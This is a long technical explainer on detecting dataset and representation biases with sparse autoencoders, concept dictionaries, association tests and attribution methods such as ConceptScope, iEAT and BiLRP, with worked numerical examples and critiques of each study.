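A concept here is a direction in a representation that responds to one recognisable feature. Researchers usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few concepts.

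### How a sparse autoencoder works

The network has two parts. An encoder turns a representation $z$ into a list of activations $a$, one for each concept in the dictionary. A decoder multiplies each concept's direction by its activation and adds up the results to rebuild the representation:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,z+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat z=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the numbers in the W's and b's, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the concept directions. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a concept can be absent or present to some degree, but never negative. The loss has two terms:

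$$\mathcal L=\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k a_k$$

The training loss has two terms. The first is the error in rebuilding the representation, and the second is a sparsity penalty that grows with every activation and so pushes most of them to zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Neither approach uses labels.

The dictionary usually has many more concepts than the representation has numbers. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this is because a whole dataset may span many concepts, but a single sentence or image contains only a few.

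In the invented photographs, the beach turtle had the vector (3, 4) and the underwater turtle (4, −3). Suppose the dictionary contains turtle (1, 0), sand (0, 1) and water (0, −1). The beach turtle is then 3 parts turtle and 4 parts sand, and with λ = 1 the loss is 7, all from the penalty. Lowering the activations to 2.5 and 3.5 adds 0.5 of error but removes 1 of penalty, so the loss falls to 6.5, the lowest possible. Each activation has dropped by λ/2. A feature weaker than λ/2 would drop to zero, so the description can omit faint features.

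This dictionary has no direction for deckchairs, so it represents the deckchair on a beach, at (4, 3), as a strong turtle activation plus some sand. A dictionary with thousands of concepts makes this mistake less likely, but an activation still means only that the representation points partly in that concept's direction.

The learned concepts don't come with names. To name one, a person or (more often) a language model looks at the items that activate it most and describes what they have in common. Peng and colleagues describe a way to check the name, in which a language model marks which texts in a set contain the named thing and the analyst measures how well the marks agree with the activations. This check is useful because the strongest examples can make a concept look narrower than it is. For example, a concept whose five strongest photographs all show sand might also respond, more weakly,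 to snow.

### ConceptScope

ConceptScope, the method behind the leatherback figures, first uses CLIP to divide a photograph into a 16-by-16 grid of patches and assign each patch a vector of 1,024 numbers. Choi and Lim trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 concepts on the vectors from ImageNet's training photographs. A concept's activation for a whole photograph is its average activation over the patches.

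They then discarded about nine in ten concepts: those whose activation never exceeded 0.5 in any photograph, because weaker responses did not show a clear pattern, and those whose average activation exceeded 0.1, because they responded to too many photographs to have one meaning. GPT-4o named each of the remaining 3,103 from the five images that activated it most strongly, for about $7 in total. Filtering out common concepts can hide a bias. If most photographs in a collection carried a watermark, the filter might discard the watermark concept.

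To check that ConceptScope's concepts match real features, Choi and Lim used six datasets with labelled attributes. For each attribute, they picked the best-matching concept on labelled training images and tested it on new images. The average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for captions from a vision-language model. The concepts did better on objects (0.83) and backgrounds (0.78) than on textures (0.57) and facial emotions (0.55).

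#### Is it part of the class?

The next step separates target concepts, which are needed to recognise the class, from context concepts, which merely accompany it. A turtle's shell should be a target and sand a context. Let $s(x)$ be the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for a photograph x and its vector for the class name. Because activations exist for each patch, the program can hide the patches where a concept is active, or hide everything else. Two ratios, averaged over photographs of the class, measure the effect:

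$$\text{necessity}=\frac{s(x)}{s(x\text{ without the concept})},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{s(x\text{ with only the concept})}{s(x)}$$

In Choi and Lim's example from the freight car class, the similarity for the original image was 0.25. Hiding the region that activated "freight train" lowered it to 0.20, and keeping only that region raised it to 0.27. Necessity is therefore 1.25 and sufficiency is 1.08. The alignment score is their average, about 1.17. Hiding the graffiti on the train made almost no difference, and keeping only the graffiti lowered the similarity.

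A concept counts as a target if its alignment score reaches a cut-off based on the mean and standard deviation for the class. All other concepts are contexts. The program computes the scores only for the 20 strongest concepts in each class, using 128 random photographs.

This step relies on CLIP's representation of a turtle, which might wrongly include sand. Choi and Lim tested for this problem by pasting albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP did give the ocean a higher similarity to "albatross" (0.281) than the forest (0.252). But the ocean concept's alignment scores on the two sets were only 0.83 and 0.88, compared with 1.05 and 1.15 for the seabird concept, so the method correctly treated the ocean as context. This result is reassuring, but the test covered only one class.

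#### Is it unusually strong?

A concept's strength in a class is its average activation over the class's photographs. In the last step, Choi and Lim flag a context concept as a bias if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean strength of the context concepts in that class.

Suppose the turtle class has five context concepts, with strengths of 0.30 for sand and 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04 for the others. The mean and standard deviation are both about 0.10, so the cut-off is 0.20 and the rule flags sand. If sand's strength were 0.05 instead, the mean would be 0.05, the standard deviation 0.006 and the cut-off about 0.056. The rule would then flag the concept at 0.06, although all five are almost equally common. Because the cut-off adapts to each class, the rule flags at least one concept in most classes, even if that concept is only slightly stronger than the rest. Choi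 and Lim report an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. That count alone is weak evidence of strong biases, because the rule would flag about 2.4 concepts in a class with 15 context concepts whose strengths followed a bell curve.

The rule also compares how common sand is in turtle photographs with how common other contexts are in those photographs, not with how common sand is in other classes. It could therefore flag sand even if sand were equally common in every class. An analyst who suspects a spurious correlation should also check how common the flagged concept is in other classes.

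Training the autoencoder doesn't require class labels, but both later steps do. The method doesn't require group or bias labels, and unlike Domino and FACTS, it doesn't use a classifier's errors.

### What ConceptScope found

In ImageNet and SUN397, a collection of labelled scenes, Choi and Lim found mannequins wearing necklaces, bridegrooms in East Asian settings and ice rinks in New York City. Many of ImageNet's animals had typical backgrounds: birds near water, reptiles in terrariums, insects on leaves. Some dog breeds often appeared at dog shows, and balance beams mostly at gymnastics competitions.

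These datasets have no labels for such features to check the findings against. ConceptScope beat Domino and FACTS on benchmarks with planted biases, but those biases were known in advance. The strengths also don't show which findings matter. A link between bridegrooms and East Asian settings might concern people more than one between insects and leaves, but the method treats them alike.

Choi and Lim checked whether the flagged concepts are related to classifiers' performance. They divided test photographs into four groups according to whether the target and bias concepts were each stronger or weaker than their average in the class's training photographs, and measured the accuracy of 34 ImageNet classifiers on each group. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the target was strong, lower still when only the bias concept was strong, and lowest when both were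 weak. The classifiers did worse on photographs without the usual context, even when the target was strong. This is consistent with classifiers relying on context, but photographs in unusual settings may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as an awkward angle.

### Watching a classifier correct itself

A feature can be common in the training data without affecting a classifier. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues take concepts from a classifier's internal representations and look at which ones would have to change for the classifier to correct its mistakes.

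The method begins with images that the classifier assigns to one class, such as "waterbird", and crops patches from them. Non-negative matrix factorisation then expresses the representation of each patch as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, with no negative weights. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns a dictionary without predefined concepts, but the dictionary is much smaller, with ten concepts per class for bird and face images.

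The program then takes each misclassified image and nudges its representation towards the right answer. If $L$ is the classifier's loss on the image, the new representation is

$$z'=z-d\,\nabla_z L$$

The gradient $\nabla_z L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The size of the step is set by d. The classifier doesn't change. The program compares which concepts are active before and after the step.

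The method rests on an argument about the two kinds of mistake. A waterbird that the classifier missed still has the features of a waterbird, so what it lacks is more likely to be the usual background. If the nudge adds "sea", the classifier was probably relying on the sea. A landbird mistaken for a waterbird doesn't have a waterbird's features, so the mistake probably came from something else in the picture, and the nudge should remove it. The bias score of a concept is

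$$\text{score}=\tfrac12\big(\text{net share of misses where it appears}+\text{net share of false alarms where it disappears}\big)$$

If "sea" is active in 10% of missed waterbirds before the nudge and 80% after it, the first share is 0.7. If it is active in 90% of false alarms before and 30% after, the second share is 0.6, and the score is 0.65. The argument can fail when something hides the bird, because the nudge may then add a real waterbird feature.

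The researchers treat a score above 0.55 as a sign of bias. They chose this threshold by comparing scores with the known backgrounds in Waterbirds and the known colours in a set of coloured digits. For digits, no concept scored above 0.7 in classifiers trained without the colour bias, so scores between 0.55 and 0.7 could still be false alarms. The method needs class labels on a held-out set of images and a reasonable number of mistakes. It doesn't need bias labels to score concepts, although the researchers used them to choose the threshold.

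To test whether the flagged concepts matter, the researchers removed them from each new image's representation before the classifier made its decision. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The correlations in the table are averages over the statistically significant pairs, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The recorded attribute is the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair.

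| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of flagged concepts with recorded attribute | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Correlation of other concepts with recorded attribute | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Worst-group accuracy, original classifier (%) | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 43.4 ± 2.5 |
| Worst-group accuracy, flagged concepts removed (%) | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 53.8 ± 4.1 |
| Worst-group accuracy, random concepts removed (%) | 43.7 ± 8.5 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |

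The Waterbirds results are fairly convincing. The flagged concepts match the background, with automatic labels such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds, and removing them helps much more than removing random concepts.

The CelebA results are harder to interpret. The flagged concepts match gender barely better than the others, and none has a correlation above 0.4. They mostly show the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that no single patch contains gender, because it is spread across the whole face, but that a patch can show hair length, which acts as a proxy for gender. That is plausible, and it would explain why removing the concepts helped the worst group. But the result for random removal is uncertain by 17.9 points, more than twice the 8.4-point advantage of removing the flagged concepts, so the experiment doesn't establish that the choice of concepts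 mattered.

### Coloured patches on skin

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) starts with words, whereas ConceptScope and the gradient method find directions first and words for them later. A vision-language model writes 16 descriptions of each unlabelled image, and a frozen CLIP model scores each description by how well it matches its own image compared with the others in a batch of 1,300. The score has the same form as SimCLR's contrastive loss with the sign reversed, but it compares a description with images rather than images with each other.

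The program pairs high-scoring descriptions with low-scoring ones, trains the model to make the higher-scoring one in each pair more likely, and repeats this for ten rounds. Each phrase's CLIP vector serves as a concept direction.

The score rewards phrases that distinguish images from one another. A phrase that fitted all 1,300 images equally well would score −log 1,300, or about −7.2, the same as a phrase that fitted none of them. Training therefore discourages phrases about features that every image shares, so this method, like ConceptScope, is poorly suited to finding a skew across the whole collection.

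Xiang and colleagues trained the model on photographs of plants and animals and then applied it to 29,967 images of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Some of the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, come from a collection in which coloured calibration patches lie next to the lesion, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. Without any hint about patches, the model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch".

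However, the researchers used patch labels to decide which phrases to act on. They ranked groups of phrases by how well each group identified images from the collection with patches, and kept the top ten. An analyst without those labels would have to spot the odd phrases in a long list about lesions, hairs and stickers. That may be easy for a dermatologist, who knows that an orange circle is not part of a mole, but the researchers didn't test this.

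Using the ten groups, the program flagged 6,463 training images, of which 95.5% had patches. It found 83.4% of all images with patches and missed roughly 1,200. The researchers deleted the flagged images and retrained a linear probe that predicts whether a lesion is malignant. They then inserted patches into malignant test images that the probe had classified correctly. A patch changed the prediction to "benign" 74.9% of the time with the original probe and 59.9% of the time with the retrained one.

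Part of this improvement may come from a change in class balance rather than from patches. Nearly all the deleted images were benign, so the new probe trained on a larger share of malignant ones and may have become more likely to classify any image as malignant. Deleting the same number of benign images at random would show how much of the 15-point drop this explains. The new probe still failed on most of the altered images.

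### Comparing collections of documents

Sparse autoencoders became popular for interpreting language models, but the dictionaries of concepts they learn can also describe texts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) passes each document through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and applies an existing autoencoder with 65,536 concepts to the representation of every token (a word or part of one). For each concept, it keeps the highest activation anywhere in the document. This produces a checklist of tens of thousands of features, none of which needs a human label. The documents can come from any source, because Llama only has to process their text.

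A concept is over-represented only relative to a reference distribution, which the comparison collection supplies. The program calculates the share of each collection's documents in which a concept is active, then subtracts the comparison collection's share from that of the collection being examined. If there are several comparison collections, it subtracts the highest share among them. A language model then turns the largest differences into hypotheses, and another checks them against the documents.

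Jiang and colleagues first tested this on collections with known differences. A language model scored the top five concepts against the known difference, giving 1 for the same thing, 0.5 for something related and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for film descriptions of different genres and 0.80 for chatbot answers in different tones. They then compared chatbots on 1,000 prompts and found that Grok-4 invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than nine other leading models of 2025, and clarified ambiguities 20 points more often. Directly asking a language model to find the differences cost two to eight times as much, and the differences it found were smaller on average.

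Taking the highest activation in each document has a drawback if one collection has longer documents than the other. A concept that fires by mistake on one token in a thousand would appear in about 10% of documents with 100 tokens but 63% of documents with 1,000. Many concepts could then look over-represented in the collection with longer documents, so an analyst should compare texts of similar length.

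#### Concepts that occur together

The same checklist can reveal pairs of concepts that occur together within a collection. Jiang and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of documents with each concept and $p_{ij}$ is the share with both, then

$$\text{NPMI}=\frac{\log\dfrac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}}{-\log p_{ij}}$$

This value is 0 if the concepts are unrelated and 1 if they only occur together. Many of the strongest pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the program keeps only pairs whose names have dissimilar meanings.

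As a test, the researchers hid ten generated texts among 990 from the Pile, a large collection of training text. In one version, the ten were in Croatian and full of emojis. The method found the planted pairs of traits. A language model given the texts directly found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the documents.

NPMI favours pairs of concepts that are about equally common. If ten of 1,000 texts are in Croatian and only those ten contain emojis, the NPMI is 1. If emojis appear in 100 texts, including all ten Croatian ones, it falls to 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used on real data. A model could still learn the link. A link between a rarely mentioned group and a common kind of insult could likewise fall below the threshold.

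In 5,000 internet comments from the CivilComments dataset, concepts for offensive language occurred together with concepts for race, gender and religion. A language model that reread the comments confirmed most of these links. In the Pile, a large collection of text, concepts for questions and answers occurred with concepts for software, and concepts for biographies with concepts for lists of categories. The researchers looked at the texts and traced the first link to Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and the second to Wikipedia, so both links reflect the sources that went into the collection.

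The most complete example traces a correlation from the published training data of the language model Tulu 3 to the model's behaviour. In a sample of 10,000 prompts and responses, concepts for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompt tended to occur with a concept for "hope" in the response, because the answers to many mathematics problems contained the harmless stock phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase. It had, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and it sometimes used the phrase for coding questions of the same form. The corresponding standard Llama model never did.

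### Concepts that predict an outcome

Many datasets record an outcome, such as how many clicks a headline received, but not the features that might explain it. HypotheSAEs, the method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, looks for those features in three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the representations of the texts.
2. Select the concepts that best predict the outcome.
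3. Ask a language model to name each selected concept by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't activate it at all.

The second step can use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the size of its weights and so sets most of them to zero. If $y_i$ is the outcome for text i and $a_{ik}$ the activation of concept k, LASSO minimises

$$\sum_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_k\beta_k a_{ik}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_k|\beta_k|$$

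Each concept whose weight β remains nonzero gives a hypothesis, which might be that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method needs the outcome for every text, but it doesn't need labels for the features.

On synthetic data with known answers, the method's F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than those of competing methods. On real data, including congressional speeches and online headlines, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings, while using a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power of recent methods built on language models.

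A concept can also predict an outcome for an uninteresting reason. If politics headlines attracted more clicks in general, any concept common in politics would look important. LASSO can miss a concept if its effect varies by topic. Suppose questions in headlines attract clicks in politics and deter them in sport. In a dataset with equal numbers of politics and sport headlines, the effects could cancel out and LASSO would drop the concept. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that the second step works with any statistical model, so researchers can account for variables such as the topic. They still have to know which variables to include.

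#### What human feedback rewards

Companies train chatbots partly on human feedback, in which people see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The resulting preference dataset records their choices but not their reasons. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct those reasons.

The method trains the autoencoder on the difference between the representations of the two responses, so each concept describes a way in which responses can differ, such as one being more formal. Logistic regression then estimates how each difference affects the choice:

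$$P(\text{A chosen over B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_k d_k)}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the amount of difference k between A and B. If β₀ = 0 and A has one unit more of a feature with β = 0.8, with the responses otherwise equal, the formula predicts that people choose A 69% of the time.

This design separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. If both responses are always in formal English, the data cannot show a preference for informality, however strong. A weight near zero, by contrast, means the responses did vary but the variation didn't affect people's choices.

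Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of the signal about preferences. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version that covered six datasets, reported five to ten such features per dataset. Some of the preferences were ones a developer would not want. According to Peng and colleagues, toxic responses were preferred unusually often in some of the data, and responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were preferred unusually rarely. A chatbot trained on such choices could learn to be toxic.

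#### Finding a concept and measuring it

Peng and colleagues, who also developed HypotheSAEs, address a run of disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. In one large evaluation, classifiers trained to detect 113 known features of texts did no better with an autoencoder's activations than with the original representations. This is unsurprising, since the activations are an imperfect summary of the representation and cannot contain more information.

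They answer that these tests gave the autoencoder a feature to detect, whereas it is better suited to suggesting features that nobody had specified. Once it has suggested one, the analyst can label the data for that feature directly and ignore the activations. For the turtles, the analyst would use the dictionary to discover sand, then have a person check a random sample of photographs to estimate the percentage taken on beaches. This check would expose a mistaken name or an unreliable activation, but not a feature that never appeared in the dictionary.

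### Different dictionaries from the same data

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper on this, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. The biases that an analyst finds may therefore depend partly on chance.

In the earlier example, the turtle class had a sand concept with a strength of 0.30 and four others at 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04, and ConceptScope's rule flagged sand. Suppose another run on the same photographs splits sand into dry sand, wet sand, dunes, shingle and surf, each with a strength of 0.06. Their total is still 0.30, but the cut-off for the nine concepts is now about 0.062, so the rule flags nothing.

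Choi and Lim trained four autoencoders from different starting points, and the average F1 score on labelled attributes varied by only 0.01. But this test uses the best concept in each dictionary for a known attribute, so it shows only that every dictionary contained a suitable one. The dictionaries could still produce different lists of new biases in ImageNet, because two dictionaries can both contain a good sand concept and differ in how many other concepts they have for the beach.

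One precaution is to train several autoencoders and give more weight to findings that recur. Researchers are also working on methods that produce more consistent dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, uses sparse coding, which searches for the best activations for each item separately, whereas an autoencoder's encoder estimates them in one step.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

A second objection is that some features are not single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents things that vary continuously or in a cycle. The days of the week form a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. Colours lie on a curved surface, and ages and temperatures also form smooth shapes. Moving a representation along one of these shapes, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the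 model's output smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does.

A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve in two ways. A few concepts can serve as coordinates, like the two numbers that locate a point on a circle, or many concepts can each cover one stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders produce an untidy mixture of the two, which they call dilution. In artificial data made from known shapes, small groups of concepts captured the shapes best when about four concepts could be active at once.

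This would also explain part of the instability between runs. Concepts can tile the same curve in many ways, so two dictionaries may look different but describe it equally well. The differences then matter less for reconstructing the data, but they still matter to an analyst who ranks concepts one at a time. If a collection of portraits contained too many people in their twenties and thirties, one dictionary might have a single concept for young adults and another might have eight narrow ones, each too weak to stand out.

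Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of concepts. They record which concepts are active for each item and fit a model that assigns a coupling to every pair. The coupling is positive if the two concepts tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. The negative couplings are needed because neighbouring tiles rarely respond to the same item, so a search for concepts that occur together would miss them. In the artificial data, the groups matched the original shapes without any labels. In the language model, the method found known curves and some new ones, although concepts that respond to several unrelated things make it unreliable. An analyst could then add up the activations within each group before comparing strengths. In the turtle example, the five beach concepts would then count as one group with a strength of 0.30.

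## What biases does the self-supervised model itself bring?

Clustering and concept dictionaries both take a model's representations as given. But the model's training photographs and task shape those representations, so a pattern an analyst finds in a new dataset may come partly from the model. For example, if a model places portraits of women near pictures of kitchens, clustering could group the two even in a dataset where no picture shows a woman in a kitchen.

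### Testing a model for associations

The Implicit Association Test measures people's unconscious associations by timing how quickly they sort words or pictures into paired categories. Most people sort faster when flowers are paired with pleasant things and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairs are swapped. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) adapts this into the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), which uses cosine similarities between image embeddings instead of reaction times.

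The test needs two target sets of images, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two attribute sets, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant scenes. For each target image w, it takes the average similarity to the images in A and subtracts the average similarity to those in B:

$$s(w,A,B)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size d is the difference between the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the target images:

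$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

It is positive if X leans towards A more than Y does. With target sets of equal size, it cannot exceed 2.

Suppose a model assigns (1, 0) to one pleasant picture and (0, 1) to one unpleasant picture. It assigns (5, 0) and (4, 3) to two flowers, and (3, 4) and (0, 5) to two insects. The flowers score 1.0 and 0.2, and the insects score −0.2 and −1.0. The average is 0.6 for the flowers and −0.6 for the insects, a difference of 1.2. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.72, so the effect size is 1.2/0.72, or about 1.7.

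A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the difference. It pools the target images, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. There are six ways to split four images, and only the true split gives a difference of 1.2, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. No effect could be statistically significant with only two images of each kind, but six of each give 924 splits, so p can fall to about 0.001.

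People have to choose all four sets. Steed and Caliskan took their pictures from the original psychological tests, from the CIFAR-100 dataset or from Google Image Search. Searching for "pleasantness" mostly returned cartoons and pictures of the word, so they searched for concrete examples such as "sunset" and "morgue". Sorting test pictures into "male" and "female" is group labelling on a small scale, so their description of the method as free of annotations is true only of the models' training. The test can also only check an association that somebody already suspects. For word vectors, *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes a method that searches for biased associations automatically.

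### What the test found

Steed and Caliskan tested two models trained on ImageNet's photographs without the labels. SimCLRv2 is a later version of SimCLR, and iGPT learns by predicting the next pixel of an image. They ran 15 tests based on associations that psychologists have studied in people. The table shows the effect sizes for seven of the tests, with p-values in brackets.

| Association tested | Images per target set | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
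|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant, insects with unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (<0.001) |
| Men with career, women with family | 40 | 0.62 (<0.01) | 0.74 (<0.001) |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 6 | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.38 (<0.01) |
| Light skin with pleasant, dark skin with unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 (<0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
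| Thin people with pleasant, fat people with unpleasant | 10 | 1.67 (<0.001) | −0.30 (0.74) |
| European Americans with pleasant, African Americans with unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |

On eight of the 15 tests, at least one model showed an association in the same direction as people's, with p below 0.1. That threshold is lenient, but 13 of the 30 results fell below it, compared with about three expected by chance.

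The results depend heavily on the choice of pictures. In the last row of the table, which used six pictures of each group, the estimates for both models were in the opposite direction to the human bias. In another test, which used 40 pictures of White people and 40 of Black people, iGPT associated White people with pleasant scenes (effect size 1.16, p < 0.001).

The models were not given labels for people's social groups. Steed and Caliskan suggest that they learned the associations from what appears together in photographs. For example, ImageNet's bridegrooms may be mostly white, and "wedding" is one of the words represented by the pleasant pictures, so wedding clothes and decorations could link white people with pleasantness. This is a guess, and ConceptScope later identified East Asian settings as a common context for ImageNet's bridegrooms.

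They also gave iGPT artificial pictures of the heads of five women and five men and had it complete each picture eight times. Of the 40 completions for women, 21 showed a bikini or a low-cut top. Of the 40 for men, 3 showed no shirt or a low-cut top, and 17 showed a suit or other work clothes. Five faces of each sex are too few for a reliable measurement, but the results illustrate how a model's associations could affect what it produces.

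### Training method and layer

*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) ran 39 association tests on 11 self-supervised models. All were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so they differed mainly in their pretext task.

In the final layer, the contrastive models had 8 to 12 associations with p below 0.01, whereas chance would produce about 0.4 in 39 tests. A model trained to predict how far each photograph had been rotated had none, and one trained by clustering images and predicting the clusters had two. Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that contrastive training strengthens accidental resemblances because it pulls similar images together, while rotation prediction doesn't reward grouping similar images.

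The evidence for this pattern is modest. A comparison of five contrastive models with five others gave p = 0.045, and a model that predicted the relative position of two patches was a clear exception, with one of the highest counts of associations. That model was also among the least accurate on ImageNet, so more accurate models don't necessarily have more associations.

The associations found also depend on which layer is analysed. In the contrastive models, associations became stronger and more numerous towards the output. For one model, the last two layers differed by only 0.01 percentage points in ImageNet accuracy but by 9% in the total strength of their associations. Two analysts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model by using different layers.

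Strong associations also appeared in the first layers. These layers respond to edges and colours, so it is hard to see how they could represent a stereotype about careers or weight.

### A network that has learned nothing

Sirotkin and colleagues also found many "biases" in an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights. They suspected that the test pictures were the cause, because those of pleasant scenes and light skin have brighter pixels than those of unpleasant scenes and dark skin. Even a random network can give bright pictures similar vectors.

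To check, they took 13 associations from the untrained network and shuffled the pixels of the target images, which keeps the colours but destroys the shapes. Eleven of the 13 associations remained. One test compared photographs of Abraham Lincoln and Donald Trump with pleasant and unpleasant scenes. Its p-value was 0.05 with the original photographs and 0.004 after shuffling had made both presidents unrecognisable.

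The table compares three of iGPT's effect sizes with those of the untrained network. The architectures differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Association tested | iGPT | Untrained network | Untrained network, pixels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin people with pleasant | 1.67 | 1.88 | 1.80 |
| Light skin with pleasant | 1.26 | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Men with career | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.16 |

The untrained network showed weight, skin-tone and career effects at least as large as iGPT's. The weight and skin-tone effects largely remained after the shuffling, so differences in brightness or colour could explain them. The career effect disappeared, so it must depend on how the pixels are arranged. Similar shapes or backgrounds in the pictures are a more likely cause of it than a stereotype, which an untrained network cannot have learned. SimCLRv2's association between flowers and pleasantness is more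 convincing as a learned bias, because the early layers of the untrained network showed the opposite association.

Steed and Caliskan checked their test for false alarms, but their check could not have caught this problem. They randomly divided the pictures from the flower and insect test into sets 1,000 times, and 10.3% of the divisions gave p below 0.1, close to the expected 10%. Random sets have similar brightness on average, whereas the real sets may not. The permutation test can detect a difference between two sets of pictures without identifying its cause.

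An association test therefore needs a control that uses the same pictures and an untrained model with the same architecture. Only the part of the effect that exceeds the control is evidence of something the model learned. Better pictures may also help. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), which tests models trained on images and text, takes its pleasant and unpleasant images from an existing psychological collection, although the two sets could still differ in brightness.

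Even if an association comes from brightness, a program that scored photographs for pleasantness would still give darker faces lower scores. Retraining the model on more balanced photographs might not fix the problem in that case.

Other detectors need controls too. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit, combines 13 methods for testing whether representations of medical images contain features that a classifier could misuse. On data with no such features, three of the methods raised a false alarm every time.

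### Similar for the wrong reason

Association tests compare whole sets of pictures. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues instead examined which parts of two images make their representations similar, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. Researchers use his name for models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.

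Their method, BiLRP, measures similarity with the dot product, which is a sum over the numbers in the two vectors. For the invented beach turtle (3, 4) and deckchair (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and the second number contributes 12 of it. BiLRP traces each number back through the network to the image, dividing it at every layer among the inputs that produced it:

$$\text{BiLRP}(x,x')=\sum_k R_k(x)\otimes R_k(x')$$

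Here $R_k(x)$ lists how much each region of image x contributed to the kth number. The symbol ⊗ multiplies the contribution of every region in one image by that of every region in the other. If the second number came entirely from the sand in both photographs, the sand would account for 12 of the 24, or half the similarity. The method needs no labels, but a person has to look at the highlighted regions and recognise that sand is the wrong reason.

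#### Printed text on X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions, which they call unsupervised despite the captions. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none showing COVID-19, with 535 from a GitHub collection, 342 of which showed COVID-19. When they applied BiLRP to pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, they found that much of the similarity came from text-like markings on both images.

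They then used COVID labels to train a classifier on these representations. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative cases, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH test image correctly, but misclassified 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images (40%) as COVID. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 61%.

The printed text may not fully explain the errors. Every COVID case came from GitHub, which supplied only 168 of the 2,720 negative training images. A classifier that recognised GitHub images by any feature could have made the same errors. Combining the data this way would have encouraged the classifier to rely on an image's source with almost any representation.

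#### Anglers and their fish

The problem also appeared in models trained without captions. Kauffmann and colleagues looked at ImageNet's fish classes, where people often hold the fish up for the camera. In their examples, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which both match altered copies of an image, gave pairs of photographs similar representations because of the people, and the fish contributed very little.

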